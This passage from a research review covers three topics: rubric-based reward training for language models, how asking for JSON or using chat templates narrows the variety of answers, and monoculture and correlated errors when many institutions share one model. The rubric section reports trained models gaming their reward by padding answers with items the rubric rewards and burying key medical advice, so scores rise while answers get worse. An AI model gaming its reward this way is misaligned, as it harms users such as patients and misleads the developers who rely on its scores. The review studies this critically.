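Even with the better judge, the answers got worse in ways that the rubric did not capture. When the three stronger models judged medical answers with the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Their ratings on seven-point scales show what had changed:

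| Quality, rated without the rubric | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the balance of the criteria explains much of this. They had a model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, carried 90.2% of the total weight. Only 8.6% went to verifying correctness or avoiding unwanted content. The split was less lopsided in HealthBench, at 76.1% and 22.5%.

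A rubric's author can easily list ten facts an answer should mention, but not every way it could mislead. During training, the share of presence criteria the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its answers grew much longer and contained more factual claims, including more incorrect ones. These changes occurred together, which is consistent with the rubric's imbalance having caused them but does not prove it. The researchers did not retrain the model with a more balanced rubric.

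Two other studies found that answers can get worse while their rubric score rises. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical questions and tested it on a separate set of prompts with criteria written by physicians. The training judge's score rose to 72%, while the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% and then fell. *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (2026) reports that in training for general chat, the total rubric score kept rising while the model's conciseness score fell, as did its win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests.

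### Why medicine got worse and writing improved

The same method improved answers in one field, so the damage is not inevitable. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained separate versions of the small model Qwen3-4B in four fields. The researchers measured appropriateness, which in medicine meant meeting physicians' criteria not used in training. They also had two models choose between answers from before and after training, without seeing a rubric.

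| Field | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model | GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 points | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | −11.2 points | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 points | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 points | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The results for medicine and writing are the most convincing, because both judges agreed with the change in appropriateness. In science, the judges disagreed almost completely, so the decline is much less certain. In dialogue, both judges preferred the trained model even though appropriateness had fallen.

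In medicine, the trained model wrote about four times as much as before and often made the key decision hard to find. In one example, the advice to call emergency services appeared only after 2,165 characters. The model replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and still failed both of the physicians' criteria.

The researchers could see the incentive before any training, when they edited the model's answers to 300 medical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Adding an unnecessary high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion prohibited it.

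*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem more to summing the criteria than to omissions in the rubric. To test this, the researchers kept every criterion the same and changed only how they calculated the reward from the criteria. The table shows the appropriateness of medical answers after training.

| Training reward | Appropriateness |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 |
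| Weighted sum of separate criteria | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on answer length | 27.1 |
| Points for a group of criteria only if the answer meets all of them | 34.9 |
| One overall score after reading the whole list | 36.7 |

Changing the calculation recovered about a third of the loss, while shortening the answers by 42% recovered almost none of it. Adding up criteria therefore contributes to the problem. But the version with one overall score, which did not add up criteria, still ended 17 points below the untrained model. Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation, that the rubrics omit important faults, could therefore also be right.

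The untrained model is also an imperfect standard. It scored well on appropriateness partly because its answers were cautious, and it met fewer of the detailed medical criteria than the trained versions. Language models did all of this scoring, so the scores do not measure what doctors or patients would prefer.

It is unclear why writing improved. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* suggests the reason may be that a model can work additional material into a story but tends to tack it onto medical advice. The edits are consistent with a difference between the fields, because merely naming a rubric item earned no detectable reward in writing.

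### Variety after rubric training

Rubric training could make answers more alike because many criteria recur across prompts. Yang and colleagues give "well-organized" as an example. A model can satisfy this criterion on any question by opening with a neat bulleted summary. Each time it does, training reinforces that layout, and the model comes to use it for unrelated subjects.

Something like this happened in their experiment late in ordinary rubric training, when the model's answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. In science, every answer reached the length limit.

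Yang and colleagues left out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single trick would always earn points. In the 8-billion-parameter model, omitting about half raised the stronger judge's score late in training by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 in science. It also kept the model's output less predictable. Average entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, was 0.347 in science with random omission and 0.295 without it.

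Entropy is only indirect evidence of variety. A model can phrase the same advice in many ways, which raises entropy without adding new ideas. The comparison is also between two trained models, so it doesn't show how much variety either one lost during training.

In *RISE-RL*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared sets of answers more directly. Their method finds the criteria that a model most often fails and adds as many as five of them to the prompt as hints. The model learns from the hinted answers that score above its usual average. Later in training, the method drops the hints and uses the rubric reward alone.

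They tested variety on 32 creative-writing prompts. An untrained Qwen3-4B, a version trained only on the rubric reward, and a version trained with RISE-RL each wrote six responses to every prompt, and a model judge compared the sets in pairs. RISE-RL's overall diversity score was 5.8% higher than the untrained model's. A model trained with rubrics can therefore still produce varied writing, at least when the training method encourages it to explore.

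The 5.8% figure compares RISE-RL with the untrained model, so it does not show what ordinary rubric training does. Hou and colleagues report worse coherence and style for the version trained only on the rubric reward, but those measure quality, not variety. The diversity score also averages each model's results against the other two, so replacing one model could change the others' scores, and a 5.8% gain does not mean 5.8% more distinct ideas.

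The judge was also instructed to look for variety in wording, structure, viewpoint, tone and imagery, and not to expect different plots or themes. Six stories with the same moral could score well if their narrators and styles differed. That may suit fiction prompts that already fix the plot, but the scores reveal little about whether a model gives users different advice or opinions.

Other kinds of training can reduce variety too. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) tracked models through several stages of training and found that the largest losses came at different stages in different models. On school mathematics problems, training with a right-or-wrong reward removed 37% of one model's original variety. A study that only compares a finished chat model with its original version therefore cannot attribute the loss to rubrics. To do so, it would need to measure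 the same model immediately before and after rubric training, preferably with a control group trained on a different reward.

The evidence on variety is therefore limited to an indirect entropy measure, a description of repetitive late-stage answers, and one model-judged comparison of 32 prompts. It shows that rubric training can produce templated answers and that developers can reduce this problem, but it does not show how much variety a typical rubric-trained model loses.

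### Who writes the criteria

Chen and colleagues distinguish rubrics written by human experts, by language models, and by people and models together. Models make it affordable to write separate criteria for tens of thousands of training prompts. But a person or model still has to decide in advance what a good answer contains.

The training studies by Mahmoud and colleagues, Hou and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues, along with *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, all used rubrics from RubricHub, a large collection of criteria generated automatically from reference answers. Because they share this source, their similar results are not fully independent evidence. Criteria drawn from reference answers also tend to reward what those answers include. If the reference answers all overlook the same consideration, a model trained on the rubrics gets little reward for raising it.

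Under the reward formula, a valuable point that appears nowhere in the rubric should earn no credit. In practice, model judges rewarded such points. When *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* added correct, relevant material that no criterion had asked for, the reward rose by 22.7 points in medicine, 18.9 in writing, 17.9 in dialogue and 10.8 in science. These additions also made the answers more redundant, so the extra reward gave the model another incentive to write at length.

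This is different from rewarding an original answer, because the edited answers kept their existing content and gained something extra. An answer that takes another approach may omit the expected content. For example, if a rubric for a short story gives points for vivid dialogue, a good story told entirely through letters may lose them. The training studies did not test how rubrics score good answers of this kind, although that would be the most direct way to find out whether rubrics penalize originality.

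Some developers revise the criteria during training. *RARE* (2026) replaces criteria that no longer distinguish between a model's answers with new criteria based on how those answers differ. The new criteria could reward a strength that the rubric's original author had not foreseen, but only if the model's answers already show it and the rubric generator recognizes it as a strength.

An organization can look for such answers by having people judge a sample without the rubric and comparing their scores with the rubric scores. Answers that people rate highly but that score low on the rubric would show which criteria are missing or carry too much weight. Model judges alone would be cheaper, but they may have the same blind spots.

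## How asking for a format narrows the answers a model gives

When a question has many equally good answers, models asked for JSON choose the most common one more often, even though the request includes no preference about content. Most of the evidence for this comes from very simple questions, such as "Name a tree", because researchers can count the answers exactly. Rubric training can also make answers more alike, but it does so by repeatedly rewarding the same features, and a request for JSON involves no rewards.

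### Measuring how unusual an answer is

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked language models for one-word examples of everyday categories. The first versions covered 44 models and 31 prompts, with four runs of each. Thirty prompts named a category, such as fruit or tools, and the other was "Pick a word". The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, with eight runs.

Models often give the same answer even when many would be acceptable. In the October version, "oak" made up 95% of the trees named and "hammer" 95% of the tools named. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers to "Pick a word". In 28 of the 96 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of responses.

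People also have favorite examples, so Parikh compared 20 of the categories with lists that US undergraduates had produced around 2004. The most common answer made up 69% of the models' answers on average but only 36% of the students' first answers. For trees, 31% of students put oak first. The tasks differed because the students listed as many examples as they could and each model gave only one.

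To score individual models, Parikh uses surprisal, which measures how unexpected an answer is given what the other models said:

surprisal = −log₂(share of the other models' answers that are the same)

An answer that half the field gives carries 1 bit of surprisal, one that a quarter gives carries 2 bits, and one that an eighth gives carries 3. An answer that no other model gave would have infinite surprisal, so the census adds one to every count:

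share = (number of matching answers + 1) / (number of answers from other models + number of distinct answers)

If other models gave 800 answers and there are 20 distinct answers, a unique answer has a share of 1/820, which is a surprisal of 9.7 bits. A model's score is the average surprisal of all its answers. In October, scores ranged from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5 to 5.30 bits for the open model Phi-4.

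A high score can come partly from invalid answers. Parikh checked 22 of the answers that only Phi-4 had given, and 15 were valid. Most of the other seven did not belong to the category. For example, one gave "barometer" as a type of weather.

### The same questions in JSON

In July 2026, the original 44 models answered the 31 prompts again in JSON. The new prompts replaced "Reply with one word only" with an instruction to put the word in a JSON field, and the rest of the wording stayed the same. No software enforced the format.

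| | Ordinary chat | JSON requested |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the most common answer to "Pick a word" | 41% | 64% |
| Distinct answers to "Pick a word" | 52 | 36 |
| Average surprisal across all 31 prompts | 1.80 bits | 1.58 bits |

"Pick a word" has far more possible answers than the other prompts, and the average effect was smaller. With JSON, surprisal fell from 1.80 to 1.58 bits, which corresponds to a rise from about 29% to 33% in the share of other models' answers that an answer matches. JSON therefore slightly increased agreement that was already strong.

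Asking for JSON narrowed the answers mostly by making the most common chat answers even more common. In 28 of the 31 categories, the most common answer in chat was also the most common in JSON.

Only six of the 44 models changed significantly when tested individually, after a correction for testing so many models, and all six moved toward the common answers. The most distinctive models moved the most, while those that already gave common answers had little room to move. JSON may have affected more than six models, because four runs of 31 prompts can easily miss a small change in a single model.

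A closer check with 20 samples per question found that JSON shifted 53% of the preferences that individual models showed consistently in chat, mostly toward the common answer. JSON could also produce a new preference. When asked for a color, Claude Fable 5 never answered "cerulean" in chat but always did in JSON. Developers therefore can't assume that a model's habits in chat will carry over to software that requests JSON.

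Surprisal has a weakness in this comparison, because a model's score depends on the other models' answers. Llama 4 Maverick's score rose by 0.56 bits in JSON, the largest increase of any model, because the other models converged on common answers and left Maverick's unusual ones more isolated. Maverick's own answers changed less than the typical model's, and its most frequent answer stayed the same in 24 of the 31 categories.

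The July panel lacks newer models such as GPT-6.1 Sol, but the ordinary-chat results have changed little since then. Parikh compared July's answers with those from September and October for the 41 models still available, and found that the two sets differed about as much as two random halves of the same data. There is no similar check for the JSON results.

### Which formats narrow answers

If any unusual instruction made models more cautious, every format should have narrowed their answers. The July experiment tested this with three other data formats and a made-up one that put the word in square brackets. XML puts each value between named tags, YAML puts it after a name and a colon, and CSV separates values with commas.

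| Requested format | Change in average surprisal from ordinary chat |
|---|---|
| JSON | −0.22 bits (p = 0.0002) |
| XML | −0.19 bits (p = 0.002) |
| YAML | no reliable change |
| CSV | no reliable change |
| Square brackets | +0.13 bits (p = 0.009) |

Only JSON and XML narrowed the answers, although the YAML and CSV instructions used the same field name and also gave the model a template to fill in. The field name and the template therefore can't explain the difference. The length of the instruction can't explain it either, because the CSV instruction was the longest.

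The widening with square brackets is harder to interpret because some models copied the placeholder instead of answering. The increase was 0.16 bits with these copies included, and removing them reduced it to the 0.13 bits in the table.

Constrained decoding might also have narrowed the answers, since it can distort a model's probabilities. To test this, the experiment included runs with an enforced JSON schema for the 36 models whose providers supported it. Their average surprisal was 1.79 bits in ordinary chat, 1.56 when the prompt requested JSON, and 1.53 when software also enforced it. The request therefore accounted for 0.23 bits of the narrowing and enforcement for only 0.03. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found that the request caused most of the drop in accuracy associated with structured formats.

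Enforcement has so little effect here because a schema with one text field permits any word in that field, so the mask doesn't restrict the wording of the answer. The mask also has little to correct when the prompt has already led the model to write JSON. A schema that listed the permitted answers would instead block every answer not on the list. Providers enforce schemas in different ways, so the 0.03 bits is an average over several methods, and the effect could be larger for some models.

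### Tool use as an explanation

Many models learn to use tools, such as a web search or a booking system, by writing function calls in JSON or XML. The technical report *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes an open model that writes its calls in JSON. The model in *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) writes them in XML, with JSON for more complex values. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training on calls in JSON, XML and a variant of XML that labels data types.

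Tool calls leave little room for variety. *K2-Horizon* describes an airline-reservation tool that required a field called "dob". The software had left that part of the tool's definition out of the prompt, and the model sometimes wrote "date_of_birth" instead, which caused an error. A model that learns to write the most expected thing in a tool call might carry the habit to any reply in JSON or XML. A request for YAML or CSV would not trigger the habit if the model had rarely used those formats for tools.

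This explanation fits the pattern, but no experiment has tested it directly. The best test would be to train two copies of a model, one with tool calls and one without, and compare how much a JSON request narrows their answers. Researchers could also use the differences between existing models, which would avoid training new ones. If the explanation is right, a model that learned its tool calls only in XML should give a narrower range of answers when asked for XML than when asked for JSON.

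Parikh found one suggestive link between tool-use training examples and a model's most common answer. The developers of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, published its training data and copies of the model from each stage of training. Before it was trained to follow instructions, the model never answered "Pick a word" with "serendipity" in 199 valid attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of that training, "serendipity" was its most common answer, at 14%. The tool-use examples from this stage include an imaginary tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity".

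The link is weak for two reasons. First, two smaller models with published training stages never gave that answer in 50 attempts at any stage. Second, the word came from the tool, and developers don't always train a model to reproduce what tools return. For instance, *Apertus 1.5* excludes tool outputs from the text the model learns to generate. If OLMo's developers did the same, the model could have learned the word only from the replies that followed. The finding also concerns ordinary chat, so it doesn't explain why JSON narrows answers further.

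Reasoning might also contribute to the narrowing. Among 25 models that let users turn reasoning off, Parikh found an average surprisal of 2.10 bits without reasoning and 1.54 bits with the default settings. That difference is more than twice the effect of requesting JSON. If a JSON request makes a model reason for longer, the extra reasoning could cause some of the narrowing. Recording how many tokens each model used before answering would help test this.

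### Chat templates and variety

Each model received the census questions inside its chat template. The template's markers are part of the input, not the requested format, but they may also narrow answers. The census's ordinary-chat results already include any such effect, so the narrowing from JSON is in addition to it.

Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, compared the answers of five small open models with and without the template. The nine tasks included explaining everyday facts, completing stories, and recommending books. For six of the tasks, the researchers gave each model 512 prompts and collected ten answers to each. They then converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the average distance between answers to the same prompt:

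D = average over prompts of [average over pairs of answers of (1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ))]

Here eᵢ and eⱼ are the embeddings of two answers, and their cosine is close to 1 when the meanings are similar. If three answers have pairwise cosines of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the distances are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and D is 0.2.

For the other three tasks (news articles, travel recommendations and book recommendations), each model wrote 1,024 responses. GPT-4o labelled each response with its topic, place or title, and the researchers measured how evenly the labels were spread. Their formula has a maximum of 1, but some published scores exceed 4, so the researchers apparently used a different scale. The scores can still show which prompt gave more variety within a task.

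| Task | Llama-3-8B, template | Llama-3-8B, no template | Qwen2.5-7B, template | Qwen2.5-7B, no template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from given words | 0.288 | 0.269 | 0.184 | 0.239 |
| Everyday explanations | 0.144 | 0.209 | 0.118 | 0.236 |
| Short-story completion | 0.192 | 0.385 | 0.176 | 0.374 |
| News articles | 0.054 | 0.140 | 0.120 | 0.109 |
| Travel recommendations | 1.310 | 2.503 | 1.022 | 3.368 |
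| Book recommendations | 1.488 | 4.025 | 4.297 | 4.095 |

Removing the template increased variety in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. The table includes three of the four exceptions: Llama-3-8B's sentences from given words, and Qwen2.5-7B's news articles and book recommendations. The fourth was Tulu-3-8B's travel recommendations. The differences in these four cases were fairly small. The clearest gains were in story completion, where removing the template roughly doubled the score for several models.

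Yun and colleagues then took the template apart to find out which part mattered. With three of the models, they compared four versions of the prompt:

1. The full template.
2. The same layout with meaningless markers in place of the real ones.
3. No special markers, but the plain words "user" and "assistant" before each turn.
4. Only the task.

The fourth version produced the most variety. Replacing or removing the special markers increased variety only modestly, and answers to prompts that used the plain words "user" and "assistant" still varied much less than answers to the bare task. The narrowing therefore seems to come more from presenting the task as a conversation than from the particular markers.

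A likely reason is that the conversational layout leads the model to write like an assistant. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, estimated how many plausible next tokens a model can choose from at each point. Training a model to be a helpful assistant cut this number by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from about 12 to 1.2. Starting a reply with a typical assistant phrase, such as "Sure", could also narrow the choices of a model without this training. Chat markers might similarly make an assistant-style reply more likely from the first word.

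### Variety and quality without the template

A chat model without its template may produce more varied text only because it fails at the task. It might continue the user's sentence, change the subject or repeat itself, and embedding distance doesn't distinguish a new idea from an irrelevant one.

In *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, Kwon and Zou (2026) asked 14 models to write a metaphor about time, with and without a template. With the template, most of the metaphors compared time to a river or a weaver. Without it, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. This variety looks useful, but in their main experiment, where 16 models continued vague openings such as "Actually," without a template, 6.8% of the texts contained long stretches of repetition.

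In *Mind the Gap* (a different paper from Mahajan and colleagues' paper of the same title), Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025) gave five small models the first 20 tokens of a human-written story to continue, both with and without the template. The opening kept the models on task without the template, and the template still reduced variety on nearly every measure. It also lowered the stories' quality scores, but these measured similarity to human stories, not how much readers liked them. The two prompts also differed slightly in wording, so the template's markers may not account for the whole difference.

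The template had clearer benefits in other tasks. Yun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a chat template, then tested it with and without the template. They also trained a second copy on the same data without a template.

| | Trained and tested with template | Trained with template, tested without | Trained and tested without |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 39.4% | 23.9% | 43.6% |
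| Following instructions | 30.9% | 16.5% | 31.4% |
| Writing code | 16.5% | 30.5% | 12.8% |
| Factual questions | 3.5% | 8.9% | 8.5% |
| Variety in short-story completion | 0.365 | 0.474 | 0.398 |

Removing the template after training lowered the mathematics score by more than 15 points and nearly halved the score for following instructions. The copy that never had a template did slightly better than the original on both tasks, so the losses seem to come from a mismatch between training and use. Its stories were also somewhat more varied than those written with the template. On code, however, the version trained with the template but used without it did best.

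On 805 general questions, a scoring model also rated the best of several answers written with the template higher than the best of those written without it. An organization therefore can't remove the template from an existing model without losing some answer quality. Many can't remove it at all, because the provider's software adds it automatically.

All of these template experiments used open models. The ones that measured variety with a formula used small models, with at most 14 billion parameters, which are far from the leading models of late 2026.

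### When fewer answers are a problem

The JSON experiment used one-word answers, so the word limit itself might have produced the agreement. To test this, Parikh asked the October panel the same questions without the limit. "Oak" led 95% of the longer replies, compared with 94% of the one-word answers, while "rose" fell from 93% to 85%. The limit mattered more when the answer was a person's name. Asked for a painter in one word, models answered "Picasso" 59% of the time, but in longer replies their most common answer was Vincent van Gogh. The limit apparently made models less likely to name an artist with a two-part surname.

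It is unclear whether JSON would narrow a longer answer, such as a marketing plan with ten fields. Some fields might call for stock phrases, while others might leave room for new ideas. Lee and colleagues found that formats can make writing worse, but they did not measure whether different models' texts became more alike. The July experiment used only one wording for each format, so a different wording of the JSON request might narrow answers more, less or not at all.

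The census questions have no wrong answers, and choosing "oak" over "maple" harms nobody. The results are most relevant to other tasks with many acceptable answers, such as naming a product, choosing an example for a lesson or writing job interview questions. If a thousand companies ask for interview questions in JSON, they may get a narrower set than they would in ordinary chat, although nobody has measured this for interview questions.

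When a field has only one correct value, narrowing the range of answers does no harm. If an invoice is dated March 3, every model should return March 3, and any other answer is an error. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between tasks. Solutions to a mathematics problem may differ in method but should reach the same answer, whereas creative stories should differ in elements such as plot and setting, not just wording.

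A single template can contain both kinds of field. A form for reviewing job applications might include the candidate's years of experience, which the résumé determines, and the candidate's greatest strength, on which reasonable reviewers could disagree. The "main reason for denial" field on a loan form seems to have one right answer and has room for only one, but an application may have several serious weaknesses. If requesting JSON pushes models toward the most common reason, the forms will look more consistent, but applicants will get a less complete explanation of why they were denied.

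## When many institutions rely on the same system

A borrower wrongly turned down by one lender's model can apply to another lender, but if all lenders rely on the same model, the next application may fail for the same reason. Most research on this kind of monoculture deals with shared models, so its relevance to shared formats and rubrics is partly inferred.

### How a more accurate ranking can make hiring worse

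*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of hires even if it is more accurate than the methods it replaces. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. The firms can't observe candidates' true value, so each relies on an imperfect ranking. A firm can use its own ranking, which is independent of the other firm's, or the algorithm's, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

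Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0. The rankings follow the Mallows model, one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order divides its probability by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 2 for the firms' own rankings and 2.15 for the algorithm's. A firm's own ranking then puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time, compared with 59.5% for the algorithm's. The table gives the expected value of a firm's hire.

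| | Other firm uses its own ranking | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm gains by using the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each gets 6.17, less than the 6.21 each would get if neither did.

When both firms use the same ranking, the second firm can't correct the first firm's mistake, as it could with a separate ranking. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires that person. In this example, the best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time with the shared ranking and 11.6% of the time with separate ones.

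Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a case always exists under two conditions:

1. When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top choice in either is still better on average than the second choice in the same ranking.
2. The firm that hires second does better when the first firm's ranking is less accurate, because a weaker competitor leaves better candidates behind.

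The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a firm's own ranking. By the first condition, a firm whose competitor uses the algorithm would rather use its own ranking. As the algorithm improves, it reaches a point where the two options are worth the same to that firm. By the second condition, the firm's own ranking would be worth more if its competitor didn't use the algorithm, so both firms would be better off if neither used it. A slightly better algorithm gives both firms a definite reason to adopt it but still leaves them worse off than if neither had.

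The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are small. In one, the total value of the hires falls by about 4%. In another, with three firms, each firm's expected value falls from about 0.552 to 0.551. If the algorithm is much more accurate than the firms' own rankings, sharing it improves hiring. The losses also depend on how ranking errors are modeled. In the Plackett-Luce model, another standard choice, an independent ranking is no better than an equally accurate shared one.

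### Measuring rejection by everyone

Kleinberg and Raghavan's model measures the loss to employers. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a measure of the harm to individuals, which they call outcome homogenization:

homogenization = share of people whom every decision-maker fails / product of the decision-makers' failure rates

A failure can be a rejection or an incorrect classification. The denominator is the share of people who would fail everywhere if the decisions were independent. A score of 1 therefore means that no more people fail everywhere than would by chance, and a higher score means that the same people keep failing.

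Suppose five screeners each reject half of all applicants. If their decisions are independent, 0.5⁵, or about 3%, of applicants fail all five. If all five use the same system, 50% fail all five, which is 16 times as many, so the score is 16. But the highest possible score depends on the rejection rate. Two identical lenders score 2 if they reject half of their applicants and 10 if they reject a tenth, so scores are hard to compare when rejection rates differ.

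Bommasani and colleagues used the measure to test whether sharing components makes outcomes more alike. In one set of experiments, they trained models to predict several things about people, such as whether they had a job or health insurance. They trained the models either on the same people's records or on separate samples of the same population. Sharing the records generally raised homogenization but hardly changed the error rates, so comparing accuracy would not have revealed the difference. Homogenization was also higher when measured for individuals than for racial groups, so group averages can hide people who get bad outcomes from every model.

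Sharing a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects. On photographs, outcomes were more alike among models trained from scratch than among models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers expected. On text, the result depended on how developers adapted the shared model, and outcomes were most alike when developers left it unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top.

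### The argument from exclusion

Why failing everywhere should be a moral problem, and not just bad luck, is the subject of *The Algorithmic Leviathan* by Creel and Hellman (2022). Their argument has four premises:

1. A single arbitrary decision does not usually wrong anyone. An employer who interviews only people with purple shoelaces is foolish, but employers have no general duty to pursue their own interests efficiently. Racial discrimination and broken promises are wrong for other reasons.
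2. Every screening system misjudges some qualified people. If many employers use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, they will tend to misjudge the same people.
3. Exclusion from a large share of jobs or loans severely limits a person's life, so it needs a justification.
4. An arbitrary criterion provides none, because it doesn't even serve the employer's own goals. A criterion that does serve them may still be too weak a justification for so much harm.

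Creel and Hellman conclude that wide exclusion of this kind is wrong even if the system passes the usual tests of fairness between groups. The harm comes from repeating the same error everywhere, so they suggest that an employer could keep several models of about equal accuracy and pick one at random for each decision. If one model overlooks Alice and another overlooks Juan, both applicants will get through some of the time.

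### If the number of jobs is fixed

The example of the five screeners supports this argument less well than it seems to. Sharing a system raises the share of people rejected everywhere from 3% to 50%, but passing a screening doesn't create a job. If the number of positions stays the same, so does the number of people without one, as Kenny Peng and Nikhil Garg point out in *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2023).

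*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) develops the reply with a small example. Two firms each hire one of three candidates, A, B and C, and Firm 1 chooses first. Nothing is known about the rankings, so every order is equally likely.

With a shared ranking, C is jobless only if C is ranked last. That happens in two of the six possible orders, so the chance is one third.

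With separate rankings, there are 6 × 6 = 36 equally likely pairs of rankings. C is jobless if Firm 1 ranks someone else first and Firm 2 ranks the remaining rival above C. Four of Firm 1's six possible rankings put someone else first, and for each of these, three of Firm 2's six put the remaining rival above C. That makes 4 × 3 = 12 of the 36 pairs, again one third. The same calculation applies to A and B.

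Sharing a ranking can still change who misses out. In the example with candidates worth 10, 5 and 0, exactly one candidate is left without a job whether or not the ranking is shared, but sharing it makes the best candidate slightly more likely to be the one left out.

Hedden and Raghavan argue that a shared ranking is not necessarily more likely than separate rankings to exclude a whole social group. One biased algorithm is more probable than many with the same bias, but people can lose every job without being at the bottom of any list. For example, someone whom every firm ranks second will be jobless if each firm has a different favorite. If every available algorithm put some group last, separate algorithms would be safer, since they might not all disfavor the same group. If none did, a shared algorithm could not shut out a whole group, but a combination of separate ones still could. A shared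 algorithm also makes discrimination easier to find, because auditors can trace the outcomes to one ranking.

A shared ranking also doesn't necessarily leave the same people jobless every year. Suppose Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C and Firm 2 ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, leaving B jobless. If both rankings reverse the next year, B is jobless again. If both firms instead used the ranking A, B, C and it reversed the next year, C would be jobless the first year and A the second.

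The reply works best for hiring, where a job that one person doesn't get remains open to someone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that it fails for film awards, because every jury could honor the same actor. They leave medicine to future work, but it seems to be a more serious exception. If two doctors use the same diagnostic model, the second opinion can repeat the first one's mistake, and no other patient benefits.

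### Lost information and lost exploration

Hedden and Raghavan take two other objections more seriously. One is that many imperfect judgments contain more information than a single one. In Peng and Garg's model, firms that use independent algorithms hire almost exclusively the best candidates, as long as there are enough firms and very large errors are rare. If the firms share an algorithm, the same errors remain no matter how many firms use it.

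The other objection is about exploration, or trying uncertain options to learn how good they are. Employers learn most about workers by hiring them. If a good worker makes a poor start by chance, a system that always picks the candidate who currently looks best may never try that worker again. If employers use separate systems, another employer may still hire the worker and see them do well.

Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for repeated choices between two options. Over a long enough period, groups that learn separately are more likely to produce the evidence needed to identify the better option than one group that shares everything it learns. Hiring forces some exploration, since firms with the same ranking can't all hire the same person. Even so, separate systems did better in a simulation with 100 workers and 200 rounds of hiring.

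As a solution, Hedden and Raghavan propose an ensemble, a single system that combines many systems' estimates. In their simulation of firms choosing among 1,000 candidates, an ensemble that averaged the firms' estimates led to the best hires, followed closely by separate systems and then by an ordinary shared system. With the ensemble, every firm benefits from all the estimates instead of using only its own. In the exploration simulation, the ensemble also led to the best hires overall and identified the best workers about as well as separate systems did.

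The amount of independent information therefore matters more than the number of systems, but collecting that information may be impractical. Hedden and Raghavan concede that an employer who had to ask every hiring manager for an opinion would have little reason to build an algorithm. Their simulated estimates also had independent errors, while real systems may make the same errors.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

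Language models share many errors, even when different companies developed them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong. In a set of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choices among three wrong options. In a larger set of 349 models, whose questions mostly had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

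Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models. Choosing the best model from each of several companies may therefore give less independent information than it seems to.

Shared errors limit how much combining models can help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of the models tested was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Majority voting is only one way to combine models, and it gives weak models as much influence as strong ones. A system that picked the right model for each question could do much better, but picking that model may be as hard as answering the question.

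A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal shared errors either. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared four GPT and Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. On six of them, all four were wrong. When GPT and Claude models gave the same wrong answer, each tended to give it consistently when asked repeatedly. The researchers treat this analysis as exploratory because it covers so few questions.

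### What to compare agreement with

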